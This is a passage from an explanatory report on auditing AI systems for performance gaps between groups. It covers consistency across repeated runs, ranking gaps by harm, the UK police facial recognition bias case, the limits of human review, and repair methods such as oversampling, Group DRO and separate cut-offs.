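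|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, by age | 1.26 | 1.51 | 0.75 | 3.16 |
| Biographies, by sex | 1.12 | 1.33 | 0.03 | 0.43 |
| Voices, by sex | 1.01 | 1.28 | 0.07 | 0.71 |

Separate thresholds made the benefit less equal in all three tasks. With one threshold, the lists raised the odds of recognising an emotion by 34% for women's voices and 36% for men's. With separate thresholds, the increases were 43% and 12%. The system has to add more answers to the list to reach 90% for a group that is harder for the model to classify, and a long list is little help. Several of the effects for single groups were not statistically significant, but the pattern was the same in each task.

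Cresswell and colleagues recommend giving all groups lists of the same average length. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Procedure*, reached a similar conclusion on a wider range of data, using language models in place of human decision makers. They got a good balance by setting thresholds for clusters of answers of similar difficulty instead of for groups of people. However, if the lists are equally long, those for the harder group may omit the right answer more often. A developer should report length and coverage by group and, for a high-stakes use, test the lists with the professionals who will use them.

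### The same question asked again

A language model can answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 136 families of four closely related questions, 544 in all. The questions are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers ran each question six times on 18 models and calculated how often a model would be right every time.

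| Requirement | Average of the five best models |
|---|---|
| Right on a single try | 96.9% |
| Right on four tries at the same question | 95.5% |
| Right on four tries at all four variants | 85.8% |

Each of the five models scored 96% to 98% on a single try. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the strictest requirement came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the rest came from questions it got wrong only sometimes.

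The researchers chose questions that earlier models had gotten wrong, so the results don't show how often current models fail in everyday use. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly on a single try, but nobody tested how consistent they were, so the 85.8% figure doesn't show that the models are worse than people.

The main difficulty with basing a certificate on one run per question is that very different systems can get the same score. Suppose one system always fails the same 3% of questions, and another fails every question 3% of the time. Both would score about 97%. Over 20 runs, the first would answer 97% of the questions correctly every time, and the second only 54%. The first system's developer can look for what the failed questions have in common and perhaps restrict the system's use. With the second, two applicants with identical files could get different decisions,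 and an applicant who was refused might succeed by applying again.

The developer should run each test question several times, add variants of it, and report single-try accuracy and consistency separately for each group. Repeats can't replace new questions, and a few repeats prove little about any one question. After four right answers in a row, the failure rate on that question could still be as high as 53%, at 95% confidence.

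The certificate also has to specify the model's settings. Kelly and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model in the test, from low to very high. Its single-try score rose only from 94.9% to 97.8%, but its score on the strictest requirement rose from 74.3% to 92.4%. A deployer who lowered the reasoning effort to save money would be running a much less consistent system than the one the developer tested.

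Some developers may prefer to run the model several times per case and take the majority answer. If a model is right 90% of the time on a question and its errors are independent, the majority of five runs will be right about 99% of the time. Voting doesn't help on questions the model always gets wrong, and it lowers accuracy on those it usually gets wrong.

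## Deciding which gaps must be closed before deployment

By this stage the developer has results for each group and condition. Almost any system will have gaps, meaning groups or conditions where it misses a minimum requirement or does clearly worse than elsewhere. Few developers can close every gap, and some gaps do little harm. A blocking gap is one the developer must close before anyone approves the system for a given use.

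No law or standard ranks gaps between groups, but existing methods supply most of what a ranking needs. Fraunhofer's protection requirements analysis rates the damage a failure could do. ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, shows how to trace an error to an injury. Article 9 of the AI Act adds that the remaining risk must be acceptable. Put together, they give a procedure in which the developer:

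1. lists every gap with its uncertainty, including groups and conditions that nobody tested
2. takes a gap off the list only if the system will not meet that group or condition in use
3. rates the harm an error does by its severity, whether anyone can undo it, how many people face it and how often, and how likely someone is to catch it in time
4. checks whether the law forbids the use or the gap
5. treats a gap as blocking if it leaves anyone below a floor, and ranks the rest by expected harm

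### Which gaps belong on the list

Uncertainty in test results can change which gaps should be closed first. Suppose a voice system must be at least 80% accurate, and it is right for 3,280 of 4,000 women (82%) and 34 of 40 people with a speech impairment (85%). The 95% confidence interval is about 81% to 83% for women, but about 71% to 93% for people with a speech impairment. Accuracy for people with a speech impairment could be about nine points below the minimum, so their result should rank higher in priority, despite the better score, until more tests narrow the interval.

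A group outside a system's main audience can still be exposed to its errors. Developers are often tempted to remove such a group because they had other people in mind, which is partly why Autischer and colleagues accepted the rebuilt EmoPy's result for people over 70. If 20,000 people visit the installation and 5% of them are over 70, the program will read 1,000 older faces and, at 45.61% accuracy, get about 544 of them wrong. At its accuracy for everyone else, it would get about 320 wrong.

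The reason would hold only if older people were never in front of the camera. The developer would have to write that exclusion into the intended purpose, and someone at the door would have to enforce it. For a high-risk system, even the written exclusion wouldn't be enough, because the AI Act also requires developers to consider foreseeable misuse. The researchers could have given a better reason, which is that a wrong turn in a film hurts nobody. That reason belongs to the next step, and it no longer applies once the program is used where mistakes matter.

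### Rating the harm

The protection requirements analysis of Poretschkin and colleagues gives one rating to fairness and one to reliability. These ratings determine how strictly an assessor should examine the whole system, but they don't distinguish one gap from another, so the developer must also work out the worst harm a wrong answer could do to each group. That harm can differ even when the error is the same, since a crash that bruises a 30-year-old driver may kill an 80-year-old.

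ISO 14971 defines risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it is. The manufacturer follows the chain of events from a fault to a dangerous situation and from there to an injury, and estimates the chance of each link. For a gap between groups, the chain includes the chance that somebody notices the error:

extra uncaught errors = people × extra error rate × (1 − share of errors caught)

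Take an invented program that decides benefit claims, with two gaps in its rate of wrongful refusals:

| | Self-employed claimants | Deaf claimants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10,000 | 300 |
| Extra wrongful refusals, in points | 2 | 15 |
| Extra people wrongly refused | 200 | 45 |
| Share that staff put right | 80% | 10% |
| People still wrongly refused | 40 | about 40 |

Staff correct so few of the deaf claimants' cases because appeals are made by telephone. The two gaps end up doing about equal harm, although one initially affects more than four times as many people. If staff corrected only half of the self-employed claimants' wrongful refusals, 100 people would be left instead of 40, and that gap would clearly come first. The order therefore depends heavily on the share of errors that people catch, which is usually the figure the developer knows least about.

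Many companies simplify the calculation by scoring severity and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiplying the scores. A rare death then scores 5 × 1, the same as a nuisance that happens all the time (1 × 5). The scores are only ranks, so their product means very little. ISO 14971 leaves manufacturers to set their own criteria for acceptable risk and doesn't require them to multiply scores. Sorting gaps by severity first, then comparing the number of people affected only within the same class, is safer. Irreversible harm, such as a missed cancer that has spread, belongs in a higher class than a loan refusal that the lender can reverse a week later.

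Developers have no discretion where the law prohibits a use or an outcome. Since 2 February 2025, EU law has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety purposes. The ban applies even to a system that is equally accurate for everyone. A gap that amounts to unlawful discrimination must also block deployment, however few people it affects.

### One program in three places

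How much the over-70 gap matters depends on the use. Suppose the rebuilt EmoPy is right for 45.6% of people over 70 and 68% of everyone else, and three customers want it: the art installation, a care home that wants an alert when a resident looks afraid, and a car maker that wants to warn drivers who look angry or frightened. The shares of older users are assumptions.

| | Installation | Care home | Driver monitor |
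|---|---|---|---|
| Users over 70 | 5% | 80% | 10% |
| Overall accuracy | 67% | 50% | 66% |
| Extra errors from the age gap, per 1,000 readings | 11 | 179 | 22 |
| Worst likely result of an error | The wrong scene | A frightened resident left alone | A crash |
| Gap that comes first | Race | Age | Blur, closely followed by age |
| Does that gap block approval? | No | Yes | Yes |

Nothing on the list is severe in the installation, so priority depends on how many people each gap affects. If 200 of every 1,000 visitors are Black, the 7.85-point gap between the best and worst results by race causes about 16 extra errors, compared with 11 for the age gap. The race gap also matters because the film, RIOT, puts the viewer among looters and police, where mistaking calm Black visitors for angry ones would be worse than an ordinary misreading. Accuracy by race doesn't show whether this happens. The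 developer would have to check which emotions the model confuses for each group, which would take a morning once the faces are labeled.

In the care home, the age gap is the most urgent to close by any measure. It affects four out of five residents every day, and some of them have dementia and can't tell staff that the program is wrong. If the program classifies a frightened face as calm, no alert goes out, so staff have no reason to check. Once the age gap is closed, other groups would become the priority, such as residents with facial paralysis after a stroke or with Parkinson's disease, which can make a face move less. Although residents are not at work, the nurses who walk past the camera are, so the legal ban on emotion recognition in workplaces would probably cover them unless the system ignored their faces.

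The researchers accepted 54.89% accuracy on blurred images because an operator can control blur in a gallery, but that reasoning fails in a car because its maker can't control the road. If vibration and head movement blur 30% of the images, blur causes about 40 extra errors per 1,000 readings, nearly twice as many as the age gap. Both gaps should block approval, because a wrong or missing warning at speed can contribute to a death. Under the Fraunhofer catalogue, reliability would also move from medium to high, since a wrong answer could injure someone. Nobody has tested older faces and blur together, and the combination could be worse than either figure suggests.

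The AI Act doesn't count physical states such as fatigue as emotions, so its ban on emotion recognition at work wouldn't cover a monitor that detects only drowsiness. The ban does cover detecting a lorry driver's anger, so an employer would need a genuine safety purpose to do it. An employer who kept the readings for the driver's annual appraisal would be breaking the ban.

### Total harm or a floor for everyone

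Ranking gaps by total expected harm can leave a small group's gap unaddressed. In the installation, if women made up 60% of visitors, an error rate only two percentage points higher for women than for men would cause 12 extra errors per 1,000 visitors. The age gap causes 11, even though an older visitor is far more likely to be misread than a woman. A developer who always worked on the gap with the largest total would start with women and might never get to older people if small gaps in large groups kept turning up.

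Still, there is a serious case for adding up gains and losses across groups. Suppose 10,000 people have a disease, and 100 of them belong to a small group. Doctors find 80% of cases in both groups, while a program finds 90% in the large group but only 70% in the small one. Approving the program would mean finding 990 more cases in the large group and missing 10 more in the small one. Anyone who blocks it to protect those 10 people has to explain to the other 990 why their illness counted for less, when being in a larger group doesn't make any of them less ill.

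The case for a floor rests on comparing what each individual stands to lose. In *What We Owe to Each Other*, T. M. Scanlon (1998) imagines a man trapped under electrical equipment in a television station during a World Cup match. Freeing him at once would interrupt the broadcast for fifteen minutes. Scanlon holds that the station must free him, however many people are watching, because no single viewer loses anything comparable to what he suffers. By the same reasoning, a bank couldn't justify wrongly refusing a few deaf customers by pointing to the minutes it saves for thousands of others.

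There is also a practical argument for floors, because the same people tend to be in the small group repeatedly. Someone whose face, voice or medical history is rare in the data may come last in the rankings for the hospital's, the bank's and the employer's programs, each time for a reason that looks sensible on its own.

Scanlon's example works because the two harms are so unequal, whereas with the disease program the harm on both sides is a missed diagnosis. But the hospital seldom has to choose between the two groups. If it can tell who belongs to the small group, its doctors can keep examining those 100 people and use the program for the rest. It has to choose only when nobody can identify the small group beforehand.

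A mixed rule combines most of the strengths of both positions. Where an error can do serious or irreversible harm, the developer has to show that the system's performance for every group reaches a floor, even at the unfavourable end of the confidence interval. The floor should be the minimum performance requirement or the result the group would get without the system, whichever is better. If a group is below the floor, the system cannot be approved for a use that includes that group. All other gaps are prioritised by expected uncaught harm. In the benefits example, the two gaps left equal numbers of people wrongly refused, but if only the deaf claimants are below the floor, their gap has to be closed first.

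The rule needs an exception for cases like the disease program when nobody can tell the groups apart. Enforcing the floor there would lose 99 diagnoses for each one it saved, which seems too many. A developer who relies on the exception should have to put the numbers in the file and show that the harm avoided is as serious as the harm accepted.

The AI Act's residual-risk test fits the mixed rule fairly well, since the developer has to judge both the risk from each hazard and the overall risk acceptable. ISO 14971 has the same two stages. A low overall risk therefore can't make up for an unacceptable risk from one hazard. But developers write the list of hazards themselves. If they list only "misses the disease", the average hides the results for a small group, such as patients with darker skin. The risk to that group has to be acceptable on its own only if developers list "misses the disease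 in patients with darker skin" as a separate hazard.

### Facial recognition in the UK police

British police have had to decide what to do about gaps in a system they were already using. The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody photographs. Officers submit a picture of an unknown person, often from CCTV or a phone, and software searches the database for similar faces. Forces run around 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test published in December 2025.

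The test itself is the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The laboratory, which is the UK's national measurement institute, photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 custody images. In 3,513 searches the volunteer's own picture was in the collection, and in 3,914 it was not, so that any match was false. The threshold is how similar two faces must be before the software reports them. Raising it removes false matches but also loses some true ones:

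| Threshold | True matches found | False positive rate, all | Black women | Black men | Asian women | Asian men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 20.9% | 15.8% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
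| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 48.0% | 38.6% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

At a match threshold of 0.80, a search for a Black woman who wasn't in the collection produced a false match about 100 times as often as a search for a white woman, and about 25 times as often as a search for a Black man. False match rates by sex alone (3.8% for women) or ethnicity alone (5.5% for Black people) would have hidden most of this disparity. At 0.90 there were no false matches, but the software found 99% of the Asian men who were in the collection and only 83% of the Black men. The two errors also harm different people, since a false match can lead police to an innocent person and a missed match may leave a crime unsolved.

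The person at risk from a false match is someone in the database who looks like the suspect, usually of the same sex and ethnicity. The laboratory also calculated the demographics of the top false matches if the people in the submitted pictures had the same demographic make-up as those arrested in England and Wales. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would be 9% of the top false matches, although they are about 1% of arrests, while White men would be 29%, although they are 69% of arrests.

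These rates don't carry over directly to police work. The police database is about a hundred times the size of the laboratory's, which gives more chances of a lookalike. But it presumably contains a much smaller share of Black women, which would have the opposite effect.

Police chiefs knew about the bias for more than a year before the public did. Internal documents reported in Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* show that the chiefs learned of it in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced it. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, because the share of searches with a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%. The chiefs reversed the order the next month.

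The Home Office and the police chiefs would not tell the reporters which threshold is in use, but the Home Office says the software finds the right person, if present, in over 99% of searches at the operational setting. The laboratory measured 97.4% at 0.85 and 99.0% at 0.80, which suggests a setting of about 0.80 or lower.

Whether the reversal was defensible depends on how many of the lost leads were true matches. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7 true matches in every 100, a far smaller drop than the forces saw. Either most of the leads the forces lost were false, and the higher threshold did little harm, or police pictures are so much worse than the volunteers' photographs that even true matches get low scores. In that second case, the police lost many useful leads, and the laboratory's figures are a poor guide to real searches. The forces could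 have found out by checking a few hundred of the lost leads against solved cases, but Wilding and Boffey mention no such check.

False matches for Black women were a blocking gap at a setting of 0.80 under the procedure above. The harm can be serious, and the people affected never chose to take part. Raising the setting to 0.85 would have cut their false match rate from 9.9% to 1.2% while losing 1.6 true matches in 100, at least on good photographs. The chiefs compared the number of leads before and after, which measures benefit to the police. They don't seem to have set any limit on the harm to one group.

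By November 2025 no force had reported a wrongful arrest from these searches, though nobody knows how many people officers had questioned by mistake. The association of police and crime commissioners, the elected officials who oversee forces, put the absence of known harm down to luck (APCC, 2025). The data protection regulator, the ICO, had heard of the problem only the week before, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). Essex Police, by contrast, paused a different system, live facial recognition that scans passers-by, after finding possible accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

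Better software was available. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that police were running version 5.5 when the current version was 5.9, and that the vendor says upgrades have significantly reduced bias. The laboratory also tested an algorithm from another company, Idemia, intended for a new national service. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that it found 100% of true matches and made no false ones for every group, across a range of thresholds. In November 2026 the government announced plans for a law on police use of such technology and for an independent oversight body (Home Office, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, 2026). That same month, police inspectors reported that the algorithm in use was still more likely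 to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

### When an untested group counts as a failed one

The police test also has gaps. Of the 401 volunteers, 24 described their ethnicity as mixed or other, and the laboratory gave no separate result for them. It also did not report results by sex, ethnicity and age together, so there is no figure for older Black women, a group to worry about. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, cites research on another system, the best performer of its time. That system's false positive rate for West African women over 65 was 358 times its rate for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50.

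A workable rule is to treat an untested group or condition as failed when the system will foreseeably encounter it, an error would do serious harm, and there is some reason to expect worse results. Other gaps stay on the list as unknowns, and the developer collects data on them when possible. If every gap counted as neutral, a developer would do better by not testing than by testing and finding a problem, but no system could pass if every gap counted as a failure, because someone can always name another untested group.

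People of mixed ethnicity meet all three conditions. Police will certainly search for them, and false positive rates at 0.80 ranged from 0% to 9.9% across the groups the laboratory did report, so nobody can guess theirs. Poor-quality images also meet the conditions, because the laboratory used sharp photographs of people with their eyes open, whereas auditors found officers submitting blurred images and images with several faces. Facial paralysis can stay on the list as an unknown for the installation, but not for the care home.

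When manufacturers can't estimate how likely a harm is, ISO 14971 similarly requires them to list its possible consequences and use that list in judging the risk. In effect, they judge the risk by severity alone until they have a probability estimate.

### Human review as a reason to tolerate a gap

The Home Office's main defence of the police system is that the software makes no decisions. A trained user and then an investigating officer review every potential match, and they must find other evidence before acting. If they reject a false match, the person in the photograph never hears of it. The argument is sound in principle, and for many systems review is the cheapest protection available. But it makes the share of errors that reviewers catch the most important number in the ranking, and the laboratory did not measure it because operators' decisions were outside the scope of its test.

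The inspectors' report of November 2026 is the best evidence so far on what officers do in practice. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), relaying Guardian coverage, some investigators didn't know that a match was not evidence, and some made too few further enquiries. In a small number of cases, officers took inappropriate action because they relied too heavily on a match. CaraComp cites the inspectors' figures of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of which returned at least one possible match. That is nearly 600 searches a day with candidates to examine.

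Experiments suggest that reviewers miss a great deal. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, gave people lists of candidates from a system that screens passport applications. Participants made errors on more than half of the adult faces. Passport officers who used the system at work did no better than students, but a group of specialist facial examiners did 20 percentage points better. The task is harder than comparing two random faces because the software has already picked out the people who look most alike.

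People can also adopt a system's bias. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues had 457 clinicians diagnose patients with and without AI advice. Without it, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Advice from deliberately biased models, one of which leaned towards pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over, lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and showing an explanation of the model's reasoning hardly helped. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose job applicants with simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with unbiased recommendations, they chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, they followed its recommendations in up to 90% of cases.

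These experiments used invented tasks, and a detective with a week to work on a case may do better. But even good reviewers don't necessarily narrow the relative gap between groups. If officers reject 90% of false matches in every group, the false positive rates at 0.80 fall from 9.9% to about 1% for Black women and from 0.1% to 0.01% for white women. Far fewer people are harmed, but the rate for Black women is still about 100 times the rate for white women. To close the gap, reviewers would have to be much better at spotting errors in the group the software handles worst, and people are generally worse at telling apart faces of other ethnicities.

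A developer should assume that human reviewers catch no errors until someone has measured the share they catch, separately for each group and under normal working conditions. When officers review a system's matches, one way to measure this is to slip known false matches into their ordinary work and count how many they let through. The method has to change for errors that produce no alert. If a program classifies a frightened care-home resident as calm, staff have nothing to examine. Review reduces that kind of harm only if someone also checks a sample of the cases in which the system found nothing.

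## Closing a gap, restricting use or approving with conditions

A developer who finds a blocking gap can repair the system, rule out its use for the people or conditions it fails on, or release it in a limited way while collecting evidence. Developers often choose a repair before they know what causes the gap. The Graz researchers looked for more faces of people over 70 and found none, but they didn't report testing whether more would have helped.

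### Finding the cause

A system can do worse for a group because it has learned from too few examples, because the recorded answers are wrong more often, because the inputs are poorer, or because the task is harder. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, describe a test for a shortage of examples. The developer trains the model on larger and larger random samples of the training data and measures each group's error every time. The errors usually follow a learning curve of this form, where n is the number of training examples from the group:

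error = α × n^(−β) + δ

The first term shrinks as n grows, and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data of the same kind. Suppose a group's error is 50% with 400 examples, 35% with 1,600 and 27.5% with 6,400. Each fourfold increase in examples halves the error above 20%, so the error is approaching δ = 20%. If the error for everyone else is approaching 10%, more data can narrow the gap to about ten points but no further.

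Chen and colleagues studied the effect of adding training data, using a model that predicted from census data who earned more than $50,000. The difference between women's and men's false negative rates fell by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, but the trend suggested that a gap of about four percentage points would remain however much data they added. Missing information may explain part of the gap. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41.2% of the high-earning women and 15.7% of the high-earning men, so the researchers suggest dividing that job category more finely.

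If the curve is already flat, the developer can check for other causes:

| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Experts relabel a random sample from each group without seeing the system's answers | The gap shrinks under the new labels |
| Poorer inputs | The developer takes better photographs or recordings of the same people | The gap shrinks with the better inputs |
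| Harder task | Experts judge the same inputs | They also do worse for this group |
| Unsuitable model | The developer trains a more flexible model on the same data | The group's error falls |

*Detecting Explanatory Insufficiency in Learned Representations* (2026) proposes a similar set of checks for errors that persist after retraining, though only as a thought experiment.

Wrong training labels do more damage to some groups than to others. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers relabelled 25% of one group's ill patients as healthy. Models did worse for the mislabelled group when they could easily distinguish the two groups in the images. When they could hardly do so, the false labels did no significant harm, because the models learned the right pattern from the other group.

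Several causes can also act at once. *KAISEN* (2026) presents an automatic diagnosis for clinical risk models. It was right every time when researchers planted either a fault in the model or wrong labels in diabetes data. When they planted both, in six runs on two diseases, it identified only the model fault in four runs and only the wrong labels in two. A developer who relied on any of those diagnoses would have fixed only one of the two causes.

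A performance gap between groups may come from something other than the trait that defines them. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026), the sensitivity of a model that detects enlarged hearts ranged from 39% to 60% across groups defined by recorded traits, and from 10% to 98% across groups found by an automatic search. Such a search tends to turn up extremes, but the second range is wide enough that a developer should check whether an apparent age gap is caused by something else, such as the portable scanner that a hospital uses for frail patients.

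### Whether more data will help

The obvious way to close a gap is to collect more examples, and this can work very well. *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation* (Lee, Puyol-Anton and colleagues, 2025) cites a project that closed a skin disease model's performance gap between light and dark skin by retraining it on more diverse photographs.

Increasing a group's share of the training data may not improve a model's performance on that group. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) retrained models on datasets of constant size, varying a group's share from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not the retraining data included any. A skin lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the retraining data included none of them. Neither a group's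 scarcity in the original data nor the model's poor performance on it reliably predicted whether a larger share would help.

A better predictor was how differently the model represents the two groups internally. Alloula and colleagues measure this for cases with the same right answer, as a distance ε between 0 (identical) and 1. If two versions of a model differ only in the mix of groups used to retrain the final layer, then for each group:

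|change in the group's accuracy| ≤ 2ε + |change in overall accuracy|

With ε = 0.01 and unchanged overall accuracy, changing the data mix can shift a group's accuracy by at most two points. With ε = 0.17 the limit is 34 points, which rules out very little. In the experiments, however, groups that were further apart tended to gain more. In two large radiology models, balancing the data by sex or race had little effect, while balancing by camera angle or procedure raised average group accuracy by two or three points.

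A developer could measure this distance for older faces before paying for thousands of new photographs. But the experiments changed the mix of data, not the total amount, so a small distance does not prove that extra data would be useless. Alloula and colleagues also warn that companies could misuse the finding as an excuse not to invest in data for marginalised groups.

### Training for the worst-off group

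If no new data are available, the developer can give the existing examples more influence. Oversampling shows the model the rare group's examples more often, and reweighting makes each of its errors count for more. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) trains the model to do as well as possible for whichever group it currently serves worst. It chooses the model's parameters θ to

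minimise max over groups g of (1/n_g) × Σ L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where the sum runs over the n_g training cases in group g, and the loss L measures how wrong each answer is. Suppose the average loss is 0.2 for a large group and 0.6 for a small one with 2% of the cases. A change that moves these to 0.25 and 0.4 would raise the overall average from 0.208 to 0.253, so ordinary training would reject it. Group DRO would accept it, because the worst group's loss falls from 0.6 to 0.4.

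Lee and colleagues compared these methods on a program that outlines the heart in scans. To create a severe bias, they trained it on 4,221 white people and only 15 Black people. They also tried a remedy aimed at the cause. Earlier work had traced the bias mainly to parts of the image outside the heart, so they had one model find the heart and a second model outline it in a cropped image. The table gives the median Dice score, which measures overlap with an expert's outline and is 1 for a perfect match:

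| Method | Original source: white | Original source: Black | Outside hospital: white | Outside hospital: Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.896 | 0.846 | 0.886 | 0.879 |
| Oversampling | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.885 | 0.872 |
| Reweighting | 0.891 | 0.831 | not reported | not reported |
| Group DRO | 0.893 | 0.865 | not reported | not reported |
| Cropping | 0.959 | 0.937 | 0.917 | 0.903 |
| Cropping and oversampling | 0.958 | 0.941 | 0.928 | 0.920 |

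Oversampling nearly closed the gap on new people from the original source, while reweighting widened it. At the outside hospital, oversampling brought no benefit. This fits the finding by Yang and colleagues that general-purpose fairness methods often fail to carry over to other hospitals. But it is weak evidence, because the hospital supplied only 84 patients and the unadjusted model had no significant gap there. Cropping raised both groups' scores on data from both sources.

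In preliminary tests by Chen and colleagues, training a separate model for each group raised both groups' error rates, because each model had fewer examples to learn from.

### Separate cut-offs

A developer can also keep the same model and use a different cut-off score for each group. Suppose a program finds 90% of cases in group A and 70% in group B, and gives false alarms for 10% of healthy people in both. Lowering the cut-off for group B might raise its detection rate to 90% and its false alarm rate to 30%. The model is no better at distinguishing sick people from healthy people in group B, so the developer has reduced missed cases by accepting more false alarms. That may be worthwhile if a missed case can be fatal and a false alarm only leads to a blood test.

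Doctors already use different cut-offs for different groups on some measurements. They usually diagnose anaemia below 12 grams of haemoglobin per decilitre in women and below 13 in men. In hiring, American law bans separate cut-offs by race or sex, and EU law leaves very little room for treating two applicants with the same score differently because of their ethnic origin. Using separate cut-offs would also require the deployer to know everyone's group. Article 4a of the AI Act lets developers use sensitive data to correct bias but then requires them to delete the data, so it seems a poor basis for recording every applicant's ethnicity indefinitely.

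### When a gap narrows because someone loses

The easiest way to close EmoPy's age gap would be to blur the faces of everyone under 70 until the program misread them as often as it misreads older people. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) uses the term "levelling down" for making results worse for a better-served group only to reduce the gap. A training method that rewards small gaps can have the same effect. Some methods overturn correct predictions at random to equalise error rates, which Chen and colleagues consider unjustifiable in clinical tasks such as rating how ill a patient is.

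The way to check a repair is to report every group's result before and after it. In one version of the heart experiment, Lee and colleagues cropped the outside hospital's scans using outlines drawn by experts and then added oversampling. The median score fell from 0.931 to 0.918 for white patients and from 0.916 to 0.906 for Black patients. The gap shrank slightly even though both groups did worse, so reporting only the gap would have made this look like progress.

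Choosing the remedy that leaves the smallest gap can also mean passing over a better one. On data from the original source, oversampling left a gap of 0.003 and cropping left one of about 0.02, but the model performed better for Black patients with cropping (0.937) than with oversampling (0.891).

A loss for the better-served group is levelling down only if nobody else gains. A fairer program might move two of an employer's ten interview places from men to women. With Group DRO, too, a large group may lose a point so that a small one gains ten. The developer should have to show who gained, and by how much.

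### A new test after every repair

Once a developer has used test results to choose a repair, the same test can no longer measure it fairly. Suppose a system is 70% accurate for a group, and a developer tests 20 repairs that have no effect on accuracy on the same 100 people from that group. If the versions' errors were independent, the best would score about 79% by luck. In practice, the versions would fail on many of the same people, which would reduce this effect but not remove it.

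The new test should cover all the groups, since a repair for one can harm another, and should include a site not involved in the repair. This is difficult for a rare group, because each attempt needs new people, who are hard to find. Developers should therefore diagnose and repair on a separate development set and open a sealed test set only when they believe they have finished. If the system fails, they need another sealed set, large enough to support the claim.

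### Restricting the use

When no repair works, the developer can exclude the group or condition from the intended purpose. The instructions must then state the limit, but written instructions won't stop a busy nurse from using the system outside it. Where possible, the system itself should reject the input. For example, a hospital program can read the date of birth from the patient's record, and a camera can measure the light. The deployer should also log each rejection, because a system that rejects a third of a clinic's patients is probably the wrong one for that clinic.

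Restricting the conditions of use is usually better than excluding a group of people. In the earlier example of a program that checks photographs of wounds, accuracy fell to 64% for patients with dark skin in dim light but was at least 85% for them in better light. The developer could exclude patients with dark skin, or have the program reject every dim photograph and ask the patient to switch on a lamp. The second option delays patients who send dim photographs by a few seconds but lets everyone use the program.

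If excluding a group is the only option, whether it protects the group's members depends on the care they get instead. Suppose a program must find at least 80% of skin cancers but finds only 75% in one group. If the excluded patients see a dermatologist who finds 85%, ten more of every hundred cancers are found. If they see a general practitioner who finds 60%, or see nobody, at least fifteen more are missed.

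Excluding a group can also prolong the shortage of data that led to the exclusion. In 1977 the FDA advised drug companies to keep women who could become pregnant out of early trials, for their protection. It reversed this policy in 1993, partly because doctors knew too little about how drugs worked in women. A developer who excludes a group should have to set a date for reviewing the decision and provide a plan for collecting the missing evidence. The people who take part should give consent, and their care should not rely on the system's answers.

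### Limited release with a stop rule

The case for conditional approval is strongest for patients whose only alternative is a general practitioner. The program performs below the required minimum, but withholding it would leave these patients worse off. A regulator or hospital could allow it at a few clinics for a fixed period, alongside the usual examination. Follow-up has to include the patients the program cleared as well as those it flagged.

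The conditions should include a stop rule, set in advance for each group. For a program expected to miss 10% of cases, the rule might be to suspend use if it misses 10 or more of 50 confirmed cases. A program with a true miss rate of 10% would be suspended about 2% of the time, and one with a rate of 25% about 84% of the time. Repeated checks raise the risk of a false stop to about 22% after ten batches of 50 for the program that misses 10%, so the developer should also set the number of checks in advance.

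Such a rule works slowly when the group is small. If a clinic confirms ten cases a week and one in twenty comes from that group, collecting 50 cases from the group will take almost two years. A program that misses a quarter of them could miss a dozen people before anyone stopped it. The developer should therefore choose clinics where the group is common and add an immediate review of any missed case that leads to serious harm.

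### Improvements planned in advance

In the United States, a manufacturer can get approval for a device and later improvements to it at the same time. The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), calls for a description of the planned changes, the methods for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

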